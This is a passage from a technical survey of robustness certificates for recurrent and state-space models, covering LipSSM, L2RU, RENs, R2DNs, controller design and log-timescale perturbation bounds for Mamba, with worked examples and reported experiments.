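LipSSM fits the target well in all three cases, with an error at least 100 times lower than LipKernel's. LipKernel evidently failed to train well here, so the experiment gives little evidence about the value of LipSSM's infinite memory. A window of $k$ inputs misses a share $\alpha^{2k}$ of the variance of $x(t)$. At $\alpha=0.1$, a kernel of size 3 misses one part in a million, yet LipKernel's error was 27%. At $\alpha=0.9$, a kernel of size 11 misses only about 10%, yet the error was 55%. A kernel of size 11 can also reproduce any kernel of size 7 by setting the extra weights to zero, but it did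 worse every time.

It also does not test the transfer of weights between layers, because with one channel $Q$ is a single number and the certificate reduces to the product of the two layer gains.

Training adjusts 50 parameters in LipSSM and 22, 94 or 230 in LipKernel, depending on the kernel. In the largest LipKernel, 200 of the 230 belong to two free $10\times10$ matrices that help construct the certificate and are not needed after training. That model then runs with two kernels of 11 weights each, and LipSSM runs with a total of 18 weights in its two sets of $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$, so the two models are about the same size.

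The measured sensitivities of 1.1 and 1.9 match the target, so the generous limit of 10 did not make the models more sensitive than the task required. But the certificate is still 10, so a certified radius based on it would be about nine times smaller at $\alpha=0.1$ than a radius computed from the measured sensitivity. An engineer could prescribe a lower limit, or use a small semidefinite program to compute a tighter bound after training.

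At $\alpha=0.9$ the target needs the entire allowance, but the trained model reached only 6.0. One possible reason is that the training sequences rarely reach the region where the target is most sensitive. If the inputs have variance 1, the state is typically about 2.3 from zero, where tanh is almost flat. Another is that models are hard to train right at the limit. Massai and colleagues found something similar when they tested L2RU's cores on a linear target of gain 3. With the limit also at 3, the dense core ended slightly below the target's gain, but it matched that gain when the limit was somewhat looser. The measurement may also have missed the worst input.

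LipSSM was slow for its size. Training took about 100 minutes, compared with 10 for LipKernel, and inference took 3.6 to 5.8 milliseconds, compared with less than half a millisecond. Its matrix $A$ is dense, which rules out the fast form of parallel scan. After training, one could usually diagonalize $A$ and keep the certificate, apart from rounding errors, but training would still be slow.

### LipSSM next to L2RU

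LipSSM's experiments do not test one of its advantages over L2RU. Unlike L2RU's dense core, the rescaled matrix $M$ does not need as many inputs as states. For a linear core with equally many inputs and outputs, $M$ yields almost every system within the limit, whatever the state size. L2RU could adopt this core without other changes.

L2RU is closer than LipSSM to the models used in practice. A LipSSM layer has only an activation after its linear core, where L2RU has a small neural network. LipSSM also has no skip connections, which usually makes deep networks harder to train, and Yoshino and colleagues trained models of at most two layers.

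LipSSM avoids the growth with depth of L2RU's product partly by leaving out skip connections, but a tight bound is possible with them too. The function $u-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u)$ has a skip connection and a slope of either 1 or $-1$, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, whereas L2RU's rule for a layer gives $2+1=3$. Wang and Manchester describe a family of layers by Araujo and colleagues that generalizes this example to many neurons. Those layers have no memory. Combining them with a recurrence, and passing $Q$ through the skip connection as well, would bring LipSSM much closer to a standard deep state-space model.

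## Stable recurrent models with a nonlinear feedback loop (REN and R2DN)

In a layer of L2RU or LipSSM, the nonlinearity never affects the state. Recurrent equilibrium networks (RENs) feed the output of the nonlinearity back into the state, and so does a faster successor, the robust recurrent deep network, which Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2025) introduced in *R2DN*. A small example is

$$x(t+1)=0.5\,x(t)+0.4\,\varphi(x(t))+u(t)$$

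With $\varphi=\tanh$ and no input, a state near zero shrinks by about 10% per step, while a large one shrinks by nearly half because tanh saturates. An LTI core's eigenvalues fix its decay rates in advance, so it would need several states and a nonlinear readout to imitate this behavior.

### State tracking, and what contraction takes away

Researchers often justify nonlinear recurrences by pointing to state tracking, the task of maintaining a discrete state that each input updates. The simplest case is parity, which tracks whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. A harder case is tracking the order of five objects as the inputs swap them. According to *M$^2$RNN* (2026), a linear recurrence cannot solve the five-object task if its transition matrix is diagonal or does not depend on the input. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) adds that this result rests on standard conjectures in complexity theory.

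Even a linear recurrence that can represent the task has trouble with errors. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026) prove this in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*. Take a sequence of inputs that leaves the tracked state unchanged, such as two ones in a row for parity. If the recurrence is linear in its state, this sequence acts on the state as a map $F(h)=Ah+b$. The map must return the vectors $c_{\text{even}}$ and $c_{\text{odd}}$ to themselves, so subtracting gives

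$$A\,(c_{\text{even}}-c_{\text{odd}})=c_{\text{even}}-c_{\text{odd}}$$

An error that moves the state part of the way from one vector to the other therefore persists unchanged, and new errors add to it. The map $h\mapsto\tanh(2h)$ also has two stable resting points, at about $\pm0.957$, but its slope there is 0.17, so each application cuts a small error to about a sixth of its size.

Chung and colleagues trained 13 recurrent architectures on sequences of up to 60 steps and recorded the longest test sequence, up to 1,000 steps, on which accuracy stayed at 90% or above. On the task of tracking the order of three objects, a one-layer tanh network reached 1,000 steps, while one-layer Mamba did not learn the task even at the training lengths. A recurrence that is linear in its state because its gates depend only on the input reached 500 steps with one layer and 1,000 with two. These are the best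 results over a grid of settings and three random seeds, so they do not show how reliably each architecture reaches these lengths.

Barbara and colleagues write that nonlinear recurrences let small models solve tracking and recall tasks that large linear ones cannot. They cite *ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025), in which single-layer models with nonlinear recurrent cells solved parity with 100% accuracy, while a single layer of Mamba2 scored 51%, about chance. This result compares models with one layer each, so it does not test whether small nonlinear models can outperform large linear ones. On ordinary text, the nonlinear models did worse than Mamba2. Among language models of about 7 billion parameters, Mamba2 had a perplexity of 8.62 (lower is better), the two nonlinear models 9.16 and 9.19, and a transformer 9.55.

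The nonlinear models in these experiments are not guaranteed to contract, which matters a great deal for state tracking. The map $\tanh(2h)$ has slope 2 at zero, so it pushes states apart there and keeps its two memories separate. A contracting model can't do this. Suppose two input sequences differ only in their first symbol. Their parities always differ, but after that symbol the model receives identical inputs, so its two states must converge. At a contraction rate of 0.9 per step, the gap between the states after 100 steps is about 0.003% of its initial size (up to the constant $K$). RENs and R2DNs therefore cannot track parity over arbitrary lengths, and neither can a stable LTI core. Feedback still lets a contracting model compactly describe systems that forget at a speed that depends on their state, as many machines do.

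### The loop in a recurrent equilibrium network

A REN connects an LTI system to a row of scalar activations. Leaving out constant offsets, Revay and colleagues write it as

$$\begin{aligned}x(t+1)&=A\,x(t)+B_1w(t)+B_2u(t)\\ v(t)&=C_1x(t)+D_{11}w(t)+D_{12}u(t)\\ y(t)&=C_2x(t)+D_{21}w(t)+D_{22}u(t)\end{aligned}\qquad w(t)=\sigma(v(t))$$

The vector $v$ enters the activations and $w$ comes out. Because $w$ also appears in the formula for $v$, the model has to solve an equation at every time step:

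$$w=\sigma(D_{11}w+s),\qquad s=C_1x+D_{12}u$$

The word "equilibrium" refers to this implicit layer, which makes the model more general because a single row of activations can contain a deep network. For example, if the second neuron takes the first neuron's output as input within the same time step, $D_{11}$ has one nonzero entry below the diagonal and the two neurons act as two layers.

The equation need not have exactly one solution. With one ReLU neuron and $D_{11}=0.5$, $s=1$ gives $w=2$. With $D_{11}=2$, $s=1$ gives no solution, and $s=-1$ gives two, $w=0$ and $w=1$. Revay and colleagues guarantee a unique solution by requiring a diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ with positive entries such that

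$$2\Lambda-\Lambda D_{11}-D_{11}^{\top}\Lambda\succ0$$

For a single neuron this means $D_{11}<1$.

The proof of contraction uses the slope inequality for activations and a storage function, as in the tanh example from the section on semidefinite programming. It compares two runs with the same input and asks that, at every step,

$$\Delta x^{\top}P\Delta x-\Delta x_+^{\top}P\Delta x_+\;>\;2\,\Delta w^{\top}\Lambda(\Delta v-\Delta w)$$

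unless the two runs coincide, where $\Delta x_+$ is the difference at the next step. The slope inequality makes the right side nonnegative, so the stored energy of the difference always falls.

As it stands, this condition multiplies unknown matrices together. Revay and colleagues remove the products with an extra invertible matrix $E$ and the new variables $\mathcal A=EA$, $\mathcal B_1=EB_1$ and $\mathcal C_1=\Lambda C_1$. The condition then follows from

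$$\begin{bmatrix}E+E^{\top}-\mathcal P&-\mathcal C_1^{\top}&\mathcal A^{\top}\\-\mathcal C_1&2\Lambda-\Lambda D_{11}-D_{11}^{\top}\Lambda&\mathcal B_1^{\top}\\ \mathcal A&\mathcal B_1&\mathcal P\end{bmatrix}\succ0$$

with $P=E^{\top}\mathcal P^{-1}E$. The middle block is the condition for a unique solution, so a model that passes this test always has a well-defined implicit layer, as *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021) points out.

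Every block of this matrix contains at least one unknown that the designer can solve for, which gives a free parametrization. Training adjusts a square matrix $X$, and the model computes its weights from the blocks of $H=X^{\top}X+\epsilon I$, which is positive definite for any $X$. The bottom-right block is $\mathcal P$. The sum of the top-left and bottom-right blocks is $E+E^{\top}$, which determines $E$ up to a free skew-symmetric part. The other blocks give $A$, $B_1$, $C_1$, $\Lambda$ and $D_{11}$ in the same way.

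To also impose a constraint $(Q,S,R)$, the formulas add the input and output terms of the energy account to $H$ before the blocks are read from it. They also restrict $D_{22}$, the direct path from input to output, which must satisfy $\|D_{22}\|<\gamma$ for a Lipschitz bound $\gamma$. The resulting class contains all stable linear systems and all deep feedforward networks, and it can approximate any contracting system whose memory fades.

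*State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation* (2025) shrinks the state of a REN while keeping its contraction and robustness guarantees. *Contracting Neural Networks* (2026) derives sharper contraction conditions for two older families of recurrent networks, firing-rate and Hopfield networks.

### Accuracy under a Lipschitz limit

Revay and colleagues measured how a Lipschitz bound affects accuracy on vibration data from an F-16 aircraft. A shaker excites the parked aircraft, accelerometers record the response, and the model has to predict it. They trained RENs with prescribed bounds of 10 and higher, and also without a bound, then compared each model's test error with the largest sensitivity that a search could find. Tighter bounds gave less sensitive models with higher errors, so a designer can trade accuracy for robustness by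 changing one number. The L2RU experiment on water tanks lacks such a series of runs.

How much accuracy a model loses under a given bound depends on the system. A lightly damped structure strongly amplifies its input when the shaker hits one of its resonances, and a model whose bound is below that amplification cannot reproduce it. The loss of accuracy under tight bounds is therefore not necessarily a weakness of the REN formulas.

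### Removing the implicit layer

The implicit layer is slow because a general REN needs an iterative solver at every time step. The acyclic REN avoids this by keeping $D_{11}$ strictly lower triangular, so each neuron depends only on earlier ones and the model can compute them one after another. This works well on a CPU but makes poor use of a GPU, which is fast only when it runs many operations in parallel. An acyclic REN with 152 neurons that processes a 784-pixel image one pixel at a time has to compute more than 119,000 neuron values in sequence.

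R2DN sets $D_{11}=0$ and replaces the row of activations with any feedforward network $\varphi$ whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. The network can have many layers, but the model evaluates it only once per time step. Barbara and colleagues show that when $\varphi$ is an ordinary multilayer network, the model is equivalent to a REN with a sparse $D_{11}$ that connects each layer to the next. R2DN also has fewer parameters, because $k$ neurons spread over $L$ layers have about $k^2/L$ weights, while a full equilibrium layer with $k$ neurons has on the order of $k^2$. For the same number of weights, a ten-layer network has about three times as many neurons as the equilibrium layer. $\varphi$ can also be a network that no equilibrium layer reproduces, such as a 1-Lipschitz form of attention.

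Contraction now follows from the small-gain theorem. In the example at the start of this section, the linear part takes $w=\varphi(x)$ as input and outputs $v=x$, so its gain is $0.4/(1-0.5)=0.8$. The network has gain at most 1, so the loop gain is at most 0.8 and the model contracts. The slope of the update is at most $0.5+0.4=0.9$, so the difference between two runs shrinks to at most 0.9 of its size at each step. With a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.4, the loop gain could reach 1.2 and the model would fail the test. This failure is correct, because differences would grow by 10% per step if $\varphi(x)=x$.

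The small-gain test can again be too strict, because a gain ignores sign. The update $0.5x-0.6\tanh(x)$ has a slope between $-0.1$ and $0.5$, so it contracts, but its loop gain is 1.2. A REN certificate accepts it because the slope inequality records that tanh never decreases. R2DN can represent the same update in another form:

$$0.5x-0.6\tanh(x)=0.2x+0.3\,\big(x-2\tanh(x)\big)$$

The bracket has a slope between $-1$ and 1, so it is a valid choice of $\varphi$, and the loop gain is now $0.3/(1-0.2)=0.375$. More generally, as Barbara and colleagues point out, training adjusts the linear part and the network together, so it can find a split that passes the test.

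### Constructing H, E, A and B₁

The remaining task is to write down every linear part with gain below 1 from $w$ to $v$. Training adjusts $X$, $Y$, $C_1$ and $\mathcal B_1$ without restriction. As in a REN, the model starts from $X^{\top}X+\epsilon I$, which it splits into four square blocks. It adds $C_1^{\top}C_1$ to the top-left block and $\mathcal B_1\mathcal B_1^{\top}$ to the bottom-right one. In the resulting matrix $H$, call these two blocks $H_{11}$ and $H_{22}$, and the bottom-left one $H_{21}$. The model then computes

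$$E=\tfrac12(H_{11}+H_{22})+\tfrac12(Y-Y^{\top})$$

and multiplies by its inverse to get the weights, $A=E^{-1}H_{21}$ and $B_1=E^{-1}\mathcal B_1$.

For the one-state example, take $C_1=1$, $\mathcal B_1=1$, $Y=0$ and let $X^{\top}X+\epsilon I$ have diagonal entries 1.5 and off-diagonal entries 1.25. Then

$$H=\begin{bmatrix}2.5&1.25\\1.25&2.5\end{bmatrix},\qquad E=2.5,\qquad A=\frac{1.25}{2.5}=0.5,\qquad B_1=\frac{1}{2.5}=0.4$$

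The same numbers give the proof, with $2.5\,\Delta x^2$ as the storage function. The stored energy always rises by less than $\Delta w^2-\Delta v^2$, unless both differences are zero. Since $\varphi$ is 1-Lipschitz, $\Delta w^2-\Delta v^2$ is never positive, so the energy falls. No numbers that give $A=0.5$ and $B_1=0.6$ satisfy the requirement that $X^{\top}X$ be positive semidefinite.

If a model only has to be contracting, all the other weights can be chosen freely. The matrix $A$ is dense, and the number of parameters in $X$ grows with the square of the state size. Barbara and colleagues suggest using a low-rank $X$ or many small linear systems in parallel, but leave both for later work.

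A Lipschitz bound $\gamma$ adds conditions on the paths from the input and to the output. The matrices $D_{12}$, $D_{21}$ and $D_{22}$ must satisfy a joint inequality. Barbara and colleagues have no free parametrization for it, so they set $D_{22}=0$, which splits it into $D_{12}^{\top}D_{12}\prec\gamma I$ and $D_{21}^{\top}D_{21}\prec\gamma I$. The Cayley transform generates matrices that satisfy each of these.

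With $D_{22}=0$, an input can reach the output at the same time step only by passing through $\varphi$. Barbara and colleagues expect this to limit the model when the bound is tight. A small filter shows how:

$$x(t+1)=0.9\,x(t)+u(t),\qquad y(t)=u(t)-0.1\,x(t)$$

The filter with output $u - 0.1x$ removes constant signals, because the two terms cancel, and its gain is 1.05. If the model sends $u$ through $\varphi$ and adds $-0.1x$ directly, the certificate must hold for every 1-Lipschitz network, including one that flips the sign of $u$. For a constant input, the two terms then add instead of cancelling, so no certified bound can be below 2. Sending the whole output through $\varphi$ avoids this problem, but the network then uses part of its capacity to copy a linear signal.

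### Four comparisons between the two models

Barbara and colleagues compared R2DNs with acyclic RENs that had similar numbers of parameters, on a single graphics processor. Their tasks were as follows.

The first is the F-16 prediction problem. In the second, the model acts as an observer, which estimates the full state of a system from partial measurements. The system is a reaction-diffusion equation, which describes a quantity that spreads through space while a local reaction changes it. If the sequence of true states is itself a possible run of the observer, contraction makes every other run converge to it, so the error from a wrong initial estimate dies out. A trained observer, however, predicts each next state only approximately. If contraction shrinks the error to at most 0.9 of its size per step and each prediction adds an error of at most $e$, the total error settles at no more than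 $10e$.

The third task is feedback control of a linear system through the Youla–Kučera parametrization. An existing controller stabilizes the system, and the learned model receives only the difference between the measured output and the output that a linear model predicts. If the linear model is exact, the learned model's commands do not affect this difference, so there is no feedback loop around the learned model. Contraction is then enough for stability, without the gain bound that the L2RU controller for robots needs.

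In the fourth task, the model classifies images that it reads one pixel at a time. The images are handwritten digits with their pixels in a fixed scrambled order (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10).

| Task | REN inference | R2DN inference | Speedup | R2DN's performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 vibration | 283 µs | 12.6 µs | 22.4× | slightly worse |
| Observer | 375 µs | 12.5 µs | 30.0× | better |
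| Feedback control | 767 µs | 16.8 µs | 45.7× | similar |
| Scrambled MNIST | 225 ms | 8.25 ms | 27.3× | similar |
| CIFAR-10 | 157 ms | 10.8 ms | 14.5× | slightly worse |

The times in the first three rows are for one time step, and the image times cover all 784 or 1,024 pixels. R2DNs also trained much faster, except on the observer task, where training uses only one-step-ahead predictions and so evaluates the model less often.

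The REN's computation time grew almost in proportion to its number of neurons, which confirms that the implicit layer is the bottleneck. The REN for MNIST had 1.95 times as many neurons as the one for CIFAR-10 (152 against 78) and took 1.9 times as long per pixel. The R2DN had the same shape in both tasks and took about 10.5 µs per pixel in each. The speedup therefore depends on how many neurons the REN has. It also depends on the hardware, and would probably be smaller on an ordinary processor, where solving the implicit layer row by row is efficient. In a separate test with a one-state system, Barbara and colleagues varied the network size, and the R2DN's computation time grew much more slowly than the REN's as the fit improved.

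All the models in these comparisons were contracting, but none had a prescribed Lipschitz bound. As with the LRU, each model's sensitivity is finite but can grow to any size during training. The experiments show that removing the implicit layer reduces accuracy only slightly in contracting models. They do not test whether the restriction $D_{22}=0$ lowers accuracy, or how accurate an R2DN remains under a bound such as 10. Running the F-16 task with the REN's series of bounds would test both.

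### Can a nonlinear loop run in parallel?

An R2DN still processes its input one time step at a time. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026) proves that, with enough numerical precision, nonlinear recurrences can simulate any Turing machine, so a fast parallel method for all nonlinear recurrences would give an unexpected answer to a major question in complexity theory.

Contracting models may be an exception. Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues (2025) show in *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models* that when small changes in the state die out, a parallel machine can compute all $T$ states in time proportional to at most $(\log T)^2$. The method, which Danieli and colleagues also use, guesses all the states at once, linearizes every step around the guess, and solves the resulting linear recurrence with a parallel scan. The solution becomes the next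 guess. In the language models of Danieli and colleagues, three rounds were always enough, and this was up to 665 times faster than computing the states one at a time.

Using this for an R2DN would take more computation because the matrices in the scan would be dense. With the 96 states of the image tasks, each merge would take about 885,000 multiplications. Danieli and colleagues avoid dense matrices by giving every state its own recurrence, but in an R2DN the network $\varphi$ mixes the states even if $A$ is diagonal. Parallel evaluation is impossible for a controller connected to a real machine, since the next input does not exist until the machine has responded.

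### Designing a controller for a learned state-space model

A state-space layer acquires a nonlinear feedback loop as soon as someone controls it. In April 2026, Zakwan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Controller Design for Structured State-space Models via Contraction Theory*, used this to design controllers by semidefinite programming. They first fit a model to data from a machine:

$$x(t+1)=A\,x(t)+B\,S_u(u(t)),\qquad y(t)=S_y\big(C\,x(t)+D\,S_u(u(t))\big)$$

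The core is a Linear Recurrent Unit, and $S_u$ and $S_y$ are nonlinear maps assumed to be bi-Lipschitz, meaning that a change of size $d$ in the input changes the output by at least $\mu d$ and at most $\nu d$, with $\mu>0$. The lower bound ensures that a command always has some effect and a change in the state always shows in the output.

With the controller $u=Kx$, the state follows $x(t+1)=Ax(t)+BS_u(Kx(t))$. Zakwan and colleagues write the Jacobian of $S_u$ as $J=\alpha I+\beta\Delta$, where $\alpha=(\nu+\mu)/2$, $\beta=(\nu-\mu)/2$ and $\Delta$ is any matrix with norm at most 1. They then look for a $K$ and a positive definite $P$ with

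$$(A+BJK)^{\top}P\,(A+BJK)\prec(1-\rho)P\quad\text{for every such }J$$

A change of variables turns this into a single matrix inequality that a solver can handle.

How well the controller works depends on the range of slopes of $S_u$. Take $x(t+1)=0.95x(t)+S_u(u(t))$ with $u(t)=Kx(t)$. If the slope of $S_u$ lies between 0.5 and 1, the best gain is $K=-1.27$, and differences between trajectories shrink to at most 0.32 of their size per step. If the slope can be anywhere from 0.01 to 1, the best guaranteed factor is 0.93, compared with 0.95 without control.

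The proof does not fully support the theorem. A bi-Lipschitz condition limits the size of a response but not its direction. Both $S_u(u)=u$ and $S_u(u)=-u$ satisfy it with $\mu=\nu=1$, but only the first has a Jacobian of the form $\alpha I+\beta\Delta$. For $x(t+1)=0.5x(t)+S_u(u(t))$, $K=-0.6$ satisfies the inequality. The closed loop then multiplies the state by $-0.1$ at each step with the first map and by 1.1 with the second. The proof does work under the slightly different assumption that $S_u(u)-\alpha u$ has Lipschitz bound $\beta$.

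A second matrix inequality yields an observer, which runs a copy of the model and corrects it using the difference between predicted and measured outputs. Engineers can design the controller and observer separately, as the separation principle allows for linear systems. The observer's error shrinks exponentially regardless of the controller's commands, so the control loop only has to handle a decaying disturbance.

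Zakwan and colleagues tried the method on a simulated DC motor with friction and a dead zone, in which voltages below 0.4 V have no effect. The model had eight states, and its input map was a network with 32 leaky ReLU neurons, whose slopes are 0.01 or 1. Zakwan and colleagues propose to compute $\mu$ and $\nu$ from the weight norms and these slopes, but this gives only the upper limit, because two such neurons can cancel each other and leave the output constant over a range of inputs. With a single input, one could instead check the slope on each linear piece of the network.

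The controller and observer stabilized the simulated motor from ten random starting speeds between $-4$ and 4 radians per second. The proof covers only the learned model. Extending it to the motor would require a bound on the difference between the motor and the model. That bound is hard to get near the dead zone, where the motor does not respond to its input but the model is assumed to.

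## Bounding a recurrence whose coefficients depend on the input (Mamba)

The certificates for L2RU, LipSSM, REN and R2DN all rely on recurrence matrices that stay the same at every step. Mamba (Gu and Dao, 2023), the best-known state-space model for language, instead computes part of its recurrence from the input, a mechanism called selection. Each token then determines how much of the past the layer keeps.

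### Selection

A Mamba layer runs many recurrences side by side, each with a single number as its state. Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, call such a recurrence a cell. It follows the differential equation $x'=-\lambda x+bu$ with a decay rate $\lambda>0$, and moves forward at each step by an amount of time $\tau(t)$, the timescale:

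$$x(t+1)=e^{-\lambda\tau(t)}\,x(t)+\big(1-e^{-\lambda\tau(t)}\big)\frac{b(t)\,u(t)}{\lambda}$$

We write $\tau$ for the timescale that the Mamba papers call $\Delta$, because $\Delta x$ and $\Delta u$ denote differences between two runs. Training fixes $\lambda$, but the layer computes $\tau(t)$, the input weight $b(t)$ and the weights $C(t)$ that read out the state from the current input alone, as *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) emphasizes. With $\lambda=1$, a timescale of 5 keeps 0.7% of the old state, nearly resetting the cell, while a timescale of 0.001 keeps 99.9% and nearly ignores the input. This lets a layer store one token for thousands of steps and skip the tokens after it.

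The bounded real lemma does not apply to Mamba because it requires a fixed set of matrices. The gain of a linear system is also a Lipschitz bound because $f(u)-f(v)=f(u-v)$, but selection breaks this identity. Changing the input changes the number that multiplies the cell's existing state, so the effect depends on that state. If the input weight $b(t)$ is proportional to $u(t)$, the cell also accumulates $u(t)^2$, and a sum of squares has no global Lipschitz bound. Any bound for Mamba therefore needs a limit on the size of the inputs.

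Recurrences with changing coefficients can even diverge when every one of their matrices is stable, as Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic View of Mamba on Stability and Robustness*, point out. Take

$$A_1=\begin{bmatrix}0&2\\0&0\end{bmatrix},\qquad A_2=\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\2&0\end{bmatrix}$$

Applying either matrix twice erases the state, but alternating them can double its size at every step, as in $(0,1)$, $(2,0)$, $(0,4)$, $(8,0)$. Mamba avoids this growth because its cells do not mix and each has a decay factor between 0 and 1.

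Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon (2024) used this structure earlier, in *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners*, to prove that nearby states of Mamba's recurrence do not separate exponentially in the long run. According to Humphries and Midgley, the proof fixes the timescale and the weights at their values from one run, so it covers a disturbed state but not a disturbed input, which would change those values.

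### Each step as a weighted average

Write $a(t)=e^{-\lambda\tau(t)}$ for the decay factor and $c(t)=b(t)u(t)/\lambda$ for the equilibrium, the value the state would approach if the current input lasted forever. The recurrence becomes

$$x(t+1)=a(t)\,x(t)+\big(1-a(t)\big)\,c(t)$$

so the new state is a weighted average of the old state and the equilibrium. If every equilibrium lies between $-M$ and $M$ and the state starts there, the state never leaves that range.

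Bounding the decay and the input term separately misses this. Suppose $\lambda=1$ and the timescale $\tau$ varies between 0.001 and 0.1. The separate bounds combine the largest input term, which occurs at $\tau=0.1$, with the slowest decay, which occurs at $\tau=0.001$, even though a single step cannot have both timescales. The resulting bound on the state is $95M$.

Humphries and Midgley use the same structure to compare two runs. Mark the quantities of the perturbed run with a tilde, and let $e(t)=x(t)-\tilde x(t)$ be the gap between the states. Subtracting the two recurrences gives

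$$e(t+1)=a\,e(t)+(1-a)(c-\tilde c)+(a-\tilde a)\big(\tilde x(t)-\tilde c\big)$$

where $a$ and $c$ stand for their values at step $t$. The middle term is harmless, because it has the same weight $1-a$ as the equilibrium. The last term comes from selection. The two runs decay at different speeds, and the difference acts on whatever the state holds. Over a long sequence these terms could add up.

They do not add up if the timescales differ only by a bounded factor. Suppose that $\tau$ and $\tilde\tau$ differ by at most a factor $e^\rho$ at every step, so that their logarithms differ by at most $\rho$. Then

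$$|a-\tilde a|\le(e^\rho-1)(1-a)$$

The proof of this ratio lemma takes a few lines. The function $g(y)=1-e^{-y}$ is concave and starts at 0, so $g(y)/y$ falls as $y$ grows. Let $y=\lambda\tau$ and suppose the perturbed value $\tilde y=e^s y$ is larger. Then $g(\tilde y)\le e^s g(y)$, and therefore

$$a-\tilde a=g(\tilde y)-g(y)\le(e^s-1)\,g(y)=(e^s-1)(1-a)$$

The case of a smaller $\tilde y$ works the same way.

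Since $\tilde x$ and $\tilde c$ both lie between $-M$ and $M$, they are at most $2M$ apart. Let $\eta$ be the largest difference between the equilibria of the two runs. Then

$$|e(t+1)|\le a\,|e(t)|+(1-a)\,E,\qquad E=\eta+2M(e^\rho-1)$$

This is again a weighted average, now of the current gap and the constant $E$. If the runs start from the same state, the gap never exceeds $E$, regardless of the sequence length or how small the timescales are.

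With $M=1$, $\eta=0$ and $\rho=0.01$, the runs have the same equilibria, their timescales differ by about 1%, and the bound is $E=0.0201$. At $\lambda\tau=10^{-4}$, a step adds at most about $2\times10^{-6}$ to the gap and removes a fraction $10^{-4}$ of it, so the two balance when the gap is 0.0201. At $\lambda\tau=1$, a step adds up to 0.0127 and removes 63% of the gap, which also balances at 0.0201. The balance is the same in both cases because cells that forget their errors more slowly also make smaller errors at each step.

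### How close the bound is to the truth

Humphries and Midgley also construct two runs that come within a factor of about 2 of the bound. The equilibrium alternates between $+M$ and $-M$. One run has slightly longer timescales when the equilibrium is $+M$ and the other when it is $-M$. Each state settles near a weighted average of $+M$ and $-M$. With $M=1$ and $\rho=0.01$, these averages are about 0.005 and $-0.005$, so the gap approaches 0.0100. In general it approaches

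$$\eta+2M\tanh(\rho/2)$$

The factor of 2 arises because the proof allows the state and equilibrium to be $2M$ apart. They are that far apart only when they are at opposite ends of the state's range, and every step that uses this distance also shrinks it. In the construction, the state stays near zero, about $M$ from each equilibrium.

The construction is probably the worst case. A gradient search over sequences of up to 1,000 steps found no larger gap when both states started at zero. When the search began from random sequences, it came within 0.4% of the construction's gap for sequences of 300 steps or more. Humphries and Midgley have no proof that larger gaps are impossible. The theorem is uninformative for large changes, because two states between $-M$ and $M$ are never more than $2M$ apart. With $\eta=0$, the bound $E$ is below $2M$ only when the timescales differ by less than a factor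 of 2.

### Measuring the timescale additively

Cao and colleagues had already bounded the effect of an input change with the timescale free to vary. They limit the difference $|\tau-\tilde\tau|$ by a constant $\kappa$ instead of limiting the ratio. A difference of this size can change the decay factor by up to about $\lambda\kappa$ at every step, even when the cell is barely moving. For $L$ steps from a common start, the term that comes from the timescale is then

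$$2M\lambda\kappa L$$

Their summary describes this growth as slow, but it is a serious problem for a model that reads a data stream without end.

The growth is not an artifact of their proof. Suppose $\lambda=1$ and two runs start at $-1$ with their equilibrium at $+1$. One has a timescale of $10^{-6}$ at every step and the other about 0.01, so the timescales differ by about 0.01. After 100 steps, the run with the larger timescale has covered 63% of the distance to equilibrium and the other has hardly moved, so they are 1.26 apart. Any bound that assumes only a small difference between timescales must allow a gap at least this large. Assuming the timescales are close on a log scale would exclude this pair, because they differ by a factor of 10,000.

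Cao and colleagues can stop the growth by putting a positive lower limit $\tau_{\min}$ on the timescale. Their term then levels off at roughly $2M\kappa/\tau_{\min}$. The log-timescale bound gives almost the same number if we know only $\tau_{\min}$ and $\kappa$, but we can usually know more, and then it does better. Mamba computes a number $z$ from the input and sets $\tau=\log(1+e^z)$, the softplus function. A change of $\zeta$ in $z$ changes $\log\tau$ by at most $\zeta$, whatever the size of $\tau$. Softplus does not itself impose a positive lower limit, since $\tau$ approaches zero as $z$ falls and is about $10^{-21}$ at $z=-48$.

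The alternative is a map that keeps the timescale within a fixed range. With a range from 0.001 to 0.1, the additive bound for one cell levels off at up to about 26 times the log-timescale bound. The additive bound is looser because it combines the largest possible change in $\tau$, which occurs at long timescales, with the smallest $\tau$, where a given change matters most. A narrower range would reduce this gap.

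### A block trained on order-book data

Humphries and Midgley tested the theorem on limit order book data, which record the current offers to buy and sell a security. The data contain 4.55 million updates from one day in January 2021 for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. A small model takes 100 updates with 43 features each and predicts the price change over the next 100. It has width 64 and two Mamba blocks, each with 128 channels of 16 cells. They trained it once with timescales between 0.001 and 0.1 and once with softplus timescales. The predictions of the version with the fixed range had a rank correlation of 0.13 with actual returns, so it learned to predict them to some extent.

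A Mamba block normalizes its input, mixes the features and applies a short convolution. It then computes $\tau$, $b$ and $C$, runs the recurrence, multiplies the result by a gate and applies a final linear map. The normalization makes a global certificate possible because, for any raw input, it keeps each feature of a vector of length 64 within $\sqrt{63}\approx7.9$ of zero, before a learned scale and shift. Interval arithmetic propagates this bound through the block and gives a valid $M$ for every cell. The certificate then bounds the perturbation after each stage, using the theorem for the recurrence.

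The perturbation may shift every normalized feature by up to $\delta$ at every position, as in the box certificates for linear models, so the results are not comparable with L2 gains. The table gives the certified change in the output, divided by $\delta$. The additive columns use a bound like that of Cao and colleagues instead of the theorem.

| Timescale | Block | Log-timescale, any length | Additive, 5,000 steps | Additive with floor, any length |
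|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.1 | 1 | 9.3 million | 5.0 billion | 216 million |
| 0.001 to 0.1 | 2 | 6.1 million | 3.3 billion | 137 million |
| softplus | 1 | 18.5 million | 359 billion | $3.9\times10^{26}$ |
| softplus | 2 | 14.6 million | 287 billion | $4.1\times10^{22}$ |

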